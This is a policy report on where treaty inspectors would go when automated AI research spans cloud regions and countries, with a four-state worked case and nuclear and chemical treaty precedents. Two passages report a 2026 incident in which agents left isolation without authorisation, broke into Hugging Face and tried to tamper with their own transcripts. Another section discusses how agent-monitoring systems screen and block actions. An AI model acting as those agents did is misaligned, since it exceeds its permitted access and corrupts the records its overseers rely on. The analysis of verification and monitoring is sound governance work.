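# Which Place Inspectors Visit When AI Research Runs Across Cloud Regions and Countries

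## The inspection problem and a worked case

In an on-site inspection, authorised inspectors visit a place to check whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Arms control relies heavily on these visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons, inspects facilities at fixed addresses. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University.

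Automated AI research is hard to tie to one location because a project may have its staff in one country, its computers in a second and its saved results in a third, on hardware owned by a company from a fourth. An international agreement restricting such research would have to define the inspectable site, meaning the places and systems that inspectors may examine. No such agreement is in force, so a definition has to draw on draft treaties, technical proposals and the inspection rules of other fields.

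### What a restriction would forbid or cap

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks, such as writing code or running experiments, with little step-by-step human direction. AI companies already hand such agents much of their own work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' published figures. By Anthropic's own measurements, the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

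The case for a restriction rests on a feedback loop. Agents that improve AI software yield better agents, which then improve the software faster. Economists call the quantity that determines whether this loop accelerates the returns to research effort, written *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, because good ideas then get harder to find faster than the workforce of agents grows. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and the main doubt concerns computing power. If experiments need ever more of it as models grow, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not drive such an acceleration.

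What an inspector has to look at depends on what a proposal would restrict. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts research by subject. Its list includes better methods for creating frontier models (the most capable ones), training methods that work across scattered or consumer hardware, and more efficient AI chips. An international agency would sort everything on the list into research that states must monitor and research that they must ban. To check compliance with a rule like this, someone has to read code, experiment logs and research plans.

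Other proposals limit automation rather than research topics. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests limiting how long agents may work unattended, monitoring the computing power a company uses to run its own models internally, and barring agents from starting training runs or approving a model's release. The evidence of compliance is a record of which agent started each job, when, on how many chips, and who signed off.

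A weaker rule would require only advance notice. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, works through an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation before starting it. Inspectors would then focus mostly on the machines, checking how many chips exist, how they are connected, and how heavily they were used.

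### Why the parties would want to send people

Chips could in principle report on their own use, which sounds cheaper than on-site monitoring, but current monitoring technology probably has security holes that would let a chip's owner get around it, according to the draft treaty's annotations. A treaty signed now would therefore need either continuous on-site monitoring or chips that stay switched off until the technology matures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar view on the narrower task of tracking chips. International inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure that none leave, provided they are given access.

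Inspections can expose secrets, though, and states have given up agreements over that risk before. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were useful because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. War on the Rocks compares this to AI, where the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programs, and an inspector who checks one use learns something about the others.

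The cost of monitoring also affects how long an agreement lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that pause frontier AI. Cooperation holds while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. The world's stock of computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project could reach the frontier faster as the pause goes on, leaving less time to respond. In Gan's numerical example, the pause is sustainable through month 18.9, and halving the monitoring cost extends this to month 31.8. These figures come from one stylised model and are not a sound basis for planning. Still, it is plausible that a pause lasts longer when monitoring costs less, which counts against any scheme that sends inspectors to every place a project touches.

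Some research would escape inspectors under any scheme. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at the technical ideas behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of these ideas took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used to measure computing capacity. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, ideas that look good in small experiments often fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes far more hardware. Inspection is therefore a tool for large-scale research, much of which can run on rented machines.

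### A project spread over four states

In this invented case, a developer has its offices and its 200 researchers in State A. It owns no large data center and rents 4,000 AI chips from a cloud provider with headquarters in State B. The chips are in State C. Several hundred research agents run on them day and night, writing training code, launching experiments and reading the results. Every six hours the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters at that point in training, and the provider's storage service copies it to a data center in State D.

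States A, B and C have joined an agreement that forbids training runs no human has approved and limits how long agents may work unattended. State D has not joined.

The developer is the provider's tenant, meaning it rents capacity in a data center it does not run. It chose State C from the provider's menu of cloud regions, each a group of data centers in one area offered as a single location, and it probably does not know which building its chips are in. A company's home state is the state where it is legally based, so A is the developer's home state and B is the provider's. A host state is one where the hardware or data is physically located, so C hosts the chips and D hosts the spare checkpoints.

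The developer has ordinary reasons for this arrangement. It may have picked C for its cheap electricity, and it keeps copies in D in case of a fire. Scher sorts potential violators into secret state projects, established companies that mostly obey the law, and rogue academics with few resources. This developer belongs to the second group, so it should be an easy case.

Suppose the agreement gives inspectors the right to "inspect the lab". AI Frontiers makes the fullest argument for a rule like this, which it calls whole-lab inspection. Inspectors from the United States and China would get physical access to each other's frontier AI companies and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The article argues that most AI companies already keep these records, so giving inspectors access would take little more than a change of permissions.

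In State A, inspectors could learn a good deal by reading the agents' code, interviewing researchers and watching the developer's dashboard of jobs in State C. But all of this evidence comes from the developer, and a second cloud account, under a subsidiary's name or with a different provider, would not appear on the dashboard. To check the dashboard, someone has to count the machines or compare it with the provider's billing records, neither of which the developer controls.

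The logs can also be wrong without anyone at the developer lying. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents were assigned cybersecurity tests to work on in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. An inspector reading transcripts in State A would want an independent record of what the machines in State C had done.

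If the inspectors find a violation and the developer shuts everything down in State C, the checkpoint copy in State D will still contain the trained model as it was at most six hours earlier. Anyone with access to that copy and some rented chips could continue the work.

Sending the inspectors to State C instead has the opposite weakness. They could count the chips and check the cameras, but a rack of chips looks much the same whether an agent is tuning a spam filter or designing its successor. Other tenants also share the building, and they have not agreed to inspections.

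The AI Frontiers proposal includes visits to data centers and would compare chip makers' sales records with what companies declare. But it is a bargain between two parties, each of which opens its own companies to the other. The agreement in War on the Rocks is also bilateral, though the article says a real regime would need cooperation from other states that host chips, cloud services and spare training capacity. It treats a training run split across firms or jurisdictions as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from detecting a hidden cluster. In the four-state case, nobody has hidden anything, but the inspectors still have no right to enter half of the operation.

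### Territory, nationality and the limits of enforcement

Whether the inspectors can get that right depends on which state has authority over what. International law recognises several grounds for a state's authority, and two matter most here. Under the territorial principle, a state governs what happens on its territory, whoever does it. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own nationals wherever they are. Companies count as nationals, usually of the state where they are registered or have their head office.

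Jurisdiction based on territory often overlaps with jurisdiction based on nationality, so several states may validly forbid the same act. When an agent in State C starts an unapproved training run, C has authority because the chips are there, A has authority because the developer is its company, and B has a claim on the provider that supplied the machines.

But a state that can make rules for conduct abroad cannot necessarily enforce them there. The *Lotus* case is a standard illustration. In 1926 a French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after his ship reached Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1927 that international law did not stop Turkey from applying its criminal law to the collision. The court also stated that a state may not exercise its power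 on another state's territory unless some rule of international law permits it. Turkey could therefore try the officer because he was in Turkey, but it could not have sent police to Marseille to arrest him.

Enforcement jurisdiction, a state's power to carry out official acts such as searches, normally stops at its border unless the state on the other side consents.

| State | What is there | Party to the agreement | What its law can reach | Where its officials can search |
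|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer's offices and staff | Yes | The developer, at home and abroad | The developer's offices |
| B | Provider's headquarters | Yes | The provider, at home and abroad | The provider's headquarters |
| C | Chips and running agents | Yes | Everything that happens in the data center | The data center |
| D | Copies of checkpoints | No | The storage site | The storage site, but D owes the inspectors nothing |

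The second row is less clear in practice, because a provider often runs a foreign data center through a local subsidiary. The subsidiary is then a national of State C, so its obligations to State B depend on State B's control of the parent.

Unlike these states, an international inspectorate has no territory or nationals, so any power it has to enter a building comes from the state where the building stands.

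In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips through data centers in third countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that anyone shipping these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now needs a licence, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, citing a TechCrunch report from before the rule's release, adds that it would cover facilities above roughly 750 H100s, and that exporters and data center operators would have to check who owns and controls their customers. The rule therefore restricts who may rent computers in Malaysia, but does not itself give American officials the right to enter a Malaysian data center and see who is renting. It has force because the United States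 can block further chip shipments.

The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site was written with split projects in mind. It requires each state to prevent banned research within its jurisdiction and forbids states to assist such research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it or by supplying chips. According to the annotations, the list is this long because a company in one jurisdiction might hire an employee in a second to operate chips in a third, and each state should still be responsible for its part. These provisions settle which states must forbid the work, but not which place inspectors should visit, and they place no obligations on State D.

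### Where politics stands in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no treaty restricts automated AI research, and no government has published a text that would let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

The broadest call for something in that direction came on 22 September 2026, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement through the Dutch government. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they asked for mandatory testing before companies release a model, with assessment by qualified outside experts. They also asked members of the United Nations to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the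 United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. Singapore's signature is of some practical interest because it is one of the five countries in the American chip rule.

A second declaration, led by France, followed in November. Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Canada were among the governments that endorsed it, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The declaration is not binding, but it commits them to share information and build early warning of serious incidents. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the signatories acknowledge that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact".

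Separately, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to the government statements reported in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not in itself require either country to admit inspectors.

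President Trump's latest statements on AI rules conflict. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. The next day he told journalists in Washington that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has said what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

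At the same briefing, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centers outside the United States. If he carries that out, American developers may eventually work in fewer host states. But he spoke only of building, and American providers already run data centers abroad.

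## What sits where in a research project run on rented machines

In the worked case, the staff, the chips and the spare checkpoints were in three different states. A real automated experiment has more parts, and several are software or records that could be almost anywhere.

In an example published in April 2026, Anthropic gave nine research agents an open problem in AI safety and let them propose hypotheses, run experiments and share their findings on a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Anthropic was demonstrating its own product, but the example gives an idea of what one automated experiment involves. The steps below place a similar experiment on the invented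 developer's rented machines.

### One experiment, step by step

A researcher in State A types a goal, such as finding a way to train a model with a tenth less memory. She needs only a laptop and a login, so she could do this from a hotel in another country. Even the developer's office may be hard to find from its official papers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives the head office address as 548 Market Street, PMB 90375, San Francisco. PMB stands for "private mailbox".

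The goal goes to an agent, which has two parts. One is the model, whose parameters fill the memory of a group of chips. Running a trained model to get output is called inference, and the agent needs it every time it chooses its next action. The other part is an ordinary program that passes the model's output to tools, such as a code editor, and saves a transcript. This program needs no special chips, and it can run in a different building or country from the model because the two exchange little more than text.

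Suppose the agent writes training code and requests 256 chips. The request goes to the control plane, the provider's software that creates, schedules and deletes customers' machines and storage. This software checks whether the account has permission and whether chips are free, then starts the job. The control plane often runs in a different place from the machines. Amazon, for example, has long handled changes to customers' accounts and permissions in northern Virginia, while each region keeps a copy of these records for checking logins. An administrator who allows an agent to start jobs in State C may therefore be editing a record in Virginia.

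Large developers add their own scheduler on top. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has built a "proprietary orchestration layer", which assigns work to different types of chip at different cloud providers. The company says this took years of investment, keeps costs down and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. An inspector may therefore find that the location of the work changes from job to job. Only the developer has the full list of where jobs were sent, since each provider has records only of the jobs it received.

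While the job runs, the chips in State C read code and data from the provider's storage service and write logs back to it. Providers commonly keep several copies of each file within a region, often in separate buildings, in case a drive fails or a building burns. The customer usually has to turn on copying to another region. Customers have good reason to do so, since, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026.

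Checkpoints take the same route. They are tiny compared with the machines that produce them. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. A checkpoint used to resume training also includes the training algorithm's running statistics, which make it several times larger, but it still fits on a few drives.

The provider encrypts these files before storing them, and reading them requires the encryption key, a short secret number. The provider manages the keys by default, but customers can control them through the provider's key service. The large providers also let customers keep keys on their own equipment, outside the cloud. If the developer in the worked case does this, the drives are in State D and the key is in State A, so an inspector holding a drive can't read the files until someone in State A cooperates. The developer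 can also disable a key from anywhere with one command, which makes every file that depends on it unreadable until someone restores the key.

The table lists these parts for the worked case.

| Part of the experiment | Where it physically is | Who controls it | How easily it moves | What an inspector there would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who sets the goal | Developer's office in State A, or anywhere with a laptop | Developer | Very easily | The purpose of the research, if she answers honestly |
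| Model behind the agent | Memory of chips in State C | Developer, or another AI company that sells access to it | Easily, to any site with free chips and a copy of the parameters | That the chips are running a model, but not what work it is doing |
| Agent's program and transcripts | Ordinary servers in any region | Developer | Very easily | What each agent did and which jobs it started, if the transcripts are complete |
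| Control plane | Provider's servers, often outside State C | Provider | The customer cannot move it | Which account requested how many chips, when and where |
| Chips running the jobs | Racks in State C | Provider owns them, developer directs their work | Jobs move easily, hardware slowly | Number and type of chips, how they connect, how much power they draw |
| Code, datasets and logs | Provider's storage, usually in the same region as the chips | Provider runs the drives, developer decides who can read them | Easily, though large datasets take longer | With the key, what the experiment tested and found; without it, the size and date of files |
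| Checkpoints | Storage in State C, copies in State D | Same as above | Easily | With the key, the model itself; without it, that a large file exists |
| Encryption keys and user accounts | Provider's key service, or the developer's equipment in State A | Developer, unless it leaves them to the provider | Very easily | Who can open which files, and often who recently did |

Only the chips are hard to move, which is the main reason to send inspectors to data centers. Some chips are easier to move than others. Brookings notes that a thief could smuggle standalone Nvidia chips such as the H100 out of a building, while the much larger processors made by Cerebras would be harder to steal.

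### What a visitor to the data hall can and cannot see

From the outside, an AI data center can look like any other. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center construction by satellite, describes the buildings Amazon put up for Anthropic as "identical to 5-year-old traditional AWS Cloud datacenters". They differ only in their contents, and the firm expected the largest campus to hold just under a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

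Inside a data hall, an inspector can count racks, read model numbers and trace cables. The cabling is probably the most informative, because it limits what the hall can do. Thousands of chips with dense, fast links between racks can train one very large model together. With ordinary network connections, the same chips can still run thousands of separate copies of smaller models, but they would be a poor choice for a large training run. Inspecting the cabling is therefore useful for a rule that limits the size of clusters.

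Power use gives a weak hint of what the chips are doing. During a large training run, the chips calculate and then exchange results roughly in unison, so the whole hall's power draw rises and falls with them. When the chips run inference for customers, power draw follows demand instead. But some operators already smooth out the swings from training to protect the grid, for example by making chips do pointless arithmetic in the pauses. Even a perfect reading could only distinguish training from inference, since a permitted training run and a forbidden one can draw the same power.

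*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, describes several instruments that might help close the gap. Devices on the network cables could intercept the data that chips exchange and check it against the developer's declared use. Power meters could show whether the declared jobs account for the hall's total activity. Security features inside the chips could log what they run. All of these methods check the machines against a declaration, so they need one from whoever started the jobs. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews would be ready sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie.

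The provider has better records than an inspector would find in the hall. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers can learn about customers' work without opening their files. At a minimum, providers have billing information and basic technical data on how their hardware runs, from which they could probably tell whether a job is a large training run or inference, and how much computation it used. Without access to the customer's code and data, they cannot currently establish what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the machine's operator even while the chips process it, might eventually let a customer prove specific facts about a job without revealing the rest.

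According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are both its suppliers and its competitors, could "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much computing it needs. If they can learn that much from renting machines to Anthropic, an inspector with the same records could too.

Control plane records can show that an account started a job on 4,000 chips at 2 a.m. and ran it for nine days, but they may not show who or what used the account. If a developer runs all its agents under one login, the provider's records will list every job under the same name. Inspectors could not then use those records to check compliance with a rule that bars agents from starting training runs, which AI Frontiers proposes. An agreement could easily fix this by requiring developers to give each agent its own credentials, separate from those of any person.

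Control plane records contain no research content, and inspectors need the encryption keys to read the code, logs and checkpoints that do. A host state could seize every drive in State C and still have to negotiate with the developer in State A for the keys. The provider can help only if the developer has left the keys with it, so an agreement that relies on stored records would need to specify who must produce them.

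### Thirty thousand agents on one platform

The developer's records of its agents show what a job is for. In September 2026 Anthropic gave the most detailed public account so far of what such records might cover. About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering tasks on its main internal platform at any given moment in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A monitoring system screens every action before the agent carries it out. That month it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000.

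On these figures, each agent made a decision roughly every 80 seconds, day and night, and the system blocked at least 21,000 actions in the month. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that a second system reviews some of the records afterwards and flags one or two cases in every thousand. No team of visiting inspectors could read a billion decisions, so inspectors would have to sample them or run their own software over the records.

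Still, the arrangement helps inspectors. If every action passes through one checking system, that system is a natural place to record which agent started which job, on how many chips, and with whose approval. An inspector could then compare these records with those of the cloud providers, and any job that appears only in the providers' records would need an explanation.

The comparison has limits. The figures come from Anthropic and cover its main internal platform, so they do not rule out agents working elsewhere in the company. Screening also depends on the quality of the system that does it. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, so the records would need to be stored where agents cannot change them. The platform is one place only in the sense that everyone uses the same software, and its 30,000 agents could run in one cloud region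 or many.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for a report published on 5 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could not have reached this conclusion by counting chips. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the company's estimates of their progress. But Anthropic invited METR in, and McCandlish acknowledged that the company redacted much of the published report, which makes METR's work harder for others to check.

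Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. Employee-level access would be close to what a treaty inspector needs in State A, but it would not by itself include the providers' records.

### Where one developer's machines are

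Because of its prospectus, Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer that spreads its work over many suppliers. It uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists its contracts, including at least $114.5 billion with Google through July 2033, at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036, at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, and about $41.3 billion with Lambda, a smaller cloud company. Estimates of the total differ because some of these amounts are minimums and others are caps. Forlini puts it at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Tom's Hardware puts it at about $800 billion.

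The same filing shows why nobody could point to one building as the place where Anthropic does its research. The company runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so research uses the same pool of machines that serves customers. The company does not disclose how it divides this computing between training, research and customers, but Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

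The locations of some sites are public. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and 300 megawatts of capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. In August, Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, described Anthropic's six-year deal for 460 megawatts at the Monarch Compute Campus, Nscale's site in West Virginia. Nscale is based in London, so an American developer is renting machines in the United States from a British provider.

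A Norwegian deal comes closer to the worked case. Volta, a cloud company founded in early 2026, announced a six-year, $10 billion contract to supply an unnamed AI laboratory with 133 megawatts in Norway. Bloomberg identified the laboratory as Anthropic, according to Verdict's *Volta secures $10bn AI lab partnership, $5bn infrastructure programme*. Volta has about 100 staff, in London, New York and Palo Alto. The Bitcoin miner Bitdeer runs the site, in the municipality of Tydal, and the handover will take place in two phases through March 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*. An inspector who went to Tydal would meet Bitdeer's employees, but Volta holds the contract with the customer, and the people who know the purpose of the work are in San Francisco.

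Inspections would not necessarily be simpler if a developer owned more of its infrastructure. Anthropic is starting a program called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as essentially setting up its own data centers. Partners will secure the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them, so there will still be a landlord and an operator between the inspector and the developer.

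The share of this computing that crosses borders appears to be modest. Of the 893 megawatts at Memphis, West Virginia and Tydal, only the 133 at Tydal, in Norway, are outside the United States. When Anthropic announced its expanded partnership with Google and Broadcom, it said that the vast majority of the new computing capacity would be in the United States. For inspectors of this developer, dealing with several providers is already a large problem, but dealing with several host states mostly isn't one yet.

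Anthropic may also be unusual. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory*, written after the company enlarged its Google contract in late 2025, describes most AI developers as relying overwhelmingly on one large cloud provider and one chip maker. Such a developer would be easier to inspect, since one provider's records would cover nearly all of its jobs.

### Training needs nearby chips and agents do not

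How far a project can spread depends on the type of work. In training, thousands of chips work on one model. Each group of chips processes its share of the data, then all the groups combine their results and update the model before the next step begins. For a trillion-parameter model, this can mean sending about two terabytes between sites at every step, which takes 1.6 seconds over a very fast intercity connection carrying ten terabits a second. A training run repeats the exchange every few seconds for weeks, and a slower connection would leave expensive chips idle, so developers build campuses like the ones in Memphis.

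Engineers can still link sites if they pay for the connection or find ways to send less data. Google said in its 2023 report on the first Gemini models that it trained the largest of them across several data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected a new AI data center in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, about 1,000 kilometers away, over a dedicated fiber network so they could share training work. Microsoft operates both sites, and both are in the United States. Spreading a single run over several providers and borders would be harder, because each provider would have to install matching equipment and reserve capacity on the connection.

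A developer can use several providers without splitting a run, by training a model with one, copying the finished checkpoint to the others and running agents there. In April 2026, Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*), although its minimum commitment to Google is larger.

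Agent work is much easier to spread across sites. Each agent needs access to one running copy of a model, which takes up anywhere from a few chips to about a rack. The copies do not exchange results with one another. The agents can cooperate through text messages, as the nine agents in the April demonstration did on their forum, so a slow connection between sites hardly matters.

A training cluster can be almost anywhere, but its chips must be close to one another. Inference for customers can be split into small pieces, but Brookings notes that each piece benefits from being near the people waiting for answers. Research agents don't need their chips close together, and nobody is waiting for their answers, so the developer can run them wherever chips are free.

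Every site that runs a model holds a full copy of its parameters, which Brookings lists among the assets that foreign intelligence services would want to steal, so a careful developer would keep its best model at fewer sites than the technology allows. The experiments that agents launch can also need large clusters, particularly to test an idea at scale.

The number of agents a given set of chips can run is rising too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate, based on chip sales and performance data, that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. An agreement that limited agents by counting chips would need frequent revision.

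The April experiment shows how little hardware this kind of research can need. If a rented chip costs around $2.50 an hour, $18,000 buys 7,200 chip-hours, which the 4,000 chips in State C could supply in under two hours. Baker and colleagues, by comparison, designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors checking a limit on training could start with the few halls large enough to exceed it. For a limit on agents, they would have to start with the platform's records and visit the halls mainly to check whether those records account for all the chips.

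## How arms-control treaties draw the boundary of a site

Arms-control negotiators have had to define sites with unclear edges before. Nuclear laboratories spread across campuses, chemical plants share offices and pipes with their neighbours, and missiles and army units move. The treaties covering them define the inspected place in four ways.

### Nuclear sites and the building next door

The current nuclear definition of a site is a response to a failure of inspections in Iraq. Under the IAEA's standard agreement of the early 1970s, inspectors on routine visits could enter only "strategic points", places inside declared facilities, chosen in advance, where measurements would show whether nuclear material had gone missing. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (2010), a Brookhaven National Laboratory history, Iraq had pursued part of its secret weapons program at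 facilities that the IAEA was inspecting, in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) reports that the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the protocol's text. Article 18 defines a site as the area that the state marks out in its description of a nuclear facility, plus all co-located installations that provide or use "essential services". Examples include waste treatment buildings and hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. A state must give inspectors access to any place on a site, so they can now visit these neighboring buildings as well as the facility itself.

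The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit and state its reasons. If inspectors are already visiting the site for another purpose, they can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The state may request managed access, which shields sensitive items while still letting inspectors do their job.

The state draws the boundary itself, which leaves room for abuse. To limit this, the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) recommends that the state explain any odd-looking boundary, such as one that bends to leave out a building. Most sites should be one continuous area, but a site may have two or more separate parts. Ownership should not affect the boundary. The guidelines mention computing among the essential services that could bring an adjacent building into the site.

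A sample declaration for an invented country, Ruritania, shows the level of detail. It lists four security gates and 22 buildings, including the cafeteria. It leaves out three buildings that Ruritania has sold to private companies. In an attached note, Ruritania explains the change and says the new owners are willing to meet the IAEA. None of this guidance is binding. The protocol is binding, but only on states that accept it. At the end of 2025 it was in force in 144 states and for Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Malaysia, one of the countries in the American chip rule, signed in 2005 but has not brought it into force.

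Essential services are the most useful feature to borrow for computing. For a data hall, the equivalents would be the control plane, the storage service and the key service, which hold records that inspectors cannot find in the hall. However, the IAEA mostly counts services near the facility, so a state does not have to declare a power substation or sewage plant elsewhere. This limit keeps the site from growing to include every supplier. An AI agreement would have to drop it, because the control plane may be in another country, and would need a different limit. For example, it could include only systems that can start jobs or open their results.

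The protocol also has weaker rules for places outside a site. The IAEA can ask what goes on at a location it thinks might be "functionally related" to a site, and the state must make every reasonable effort to answer. The state must also declare the location of research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, anywhere in the world, if the state funds, controls or specifically authorises it. The guidelines include a sample entry for a study carried out with specialists from Ruritania, an invented country, in a second invented country.

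The duty is narrower for private research. The state need only make reasonable efforts to report such research, and only if the work concerns a few sensitive processes and takes place on the state's own territory. A similar rule for AI would not require State A to declare what its private developer does on rented chips in State C. Licensing might close this gap, because a state that approves a training run has arguably "specifically authorised" it.

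### Chemical plants under one operator

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to cover a large civilian industry whose products can have peaceful and military uses. A plant of interest to inspectors may be one of dozens in the same complex. The U.S. Department of State's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the convention's inspection rules, therefore defines three levels. A unit is the set of equipment that makes, processes or consumes a chemical. A plant is a fairly self-contained area or building with one or more units. A plant site is the "local integration" of one or more plants "under one operational control", including shared offices, laboratories, utilities and warehouses.

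A plant site must therefore be in one locality and have one operator. Two companies behind the same fence would have separate plant sites, and so would two factories that one company runs in different cities. A single management is responsible for each site and can grant access to all of it. The definition leaves out a headquarters or contract laboratory in another city, even if the decisions are made there.

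With several levels, a treaty can also give inspectors stronger rights at the centre than at the edge. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by its inspection body, the OPCW, does this for former weapons factories converted to civilian use. For ten years after the conversion, inspectors have unimpeded access to the factory at any time, but only managed access to the plant site around it. An AI agreement could likewise give inspectors full access to the records of a covered project and managed access to the rest of the data centre, where other tenants work.

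Operational control is harder to apply to rented machines, since the provider operates the building and the developer decides what the machines do. Under a literal reading of the chemical definition, Bitdeer would probably have operational control of the Norwegian site described earlier, because it runs the building, though it knows the least about the research. An agreement for computing would have to specify whether operational control means control of the building or of the jobs.

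The definition of a plant also includes, where appropriate, records of declared chemicals moving into, around and out of the site. The data center equivalent would be logs of jobs, data transfers and checkpoints. A chemical plant's shipping records were assumed to be at the plant, but a provider can keep a data center's logs anywhere.

### Settling a boundary within days

These definitions work for places a state has declared. For suspected places, the convention provides for challenge inspections, which any member state can request at any location on another member's territory or under that member's jurisdiction or control. Suspected places have no map agreed beforehand, so the convention sets out a procedure for drawing one. MIRI's draft AI agreement also has challenge inspections.

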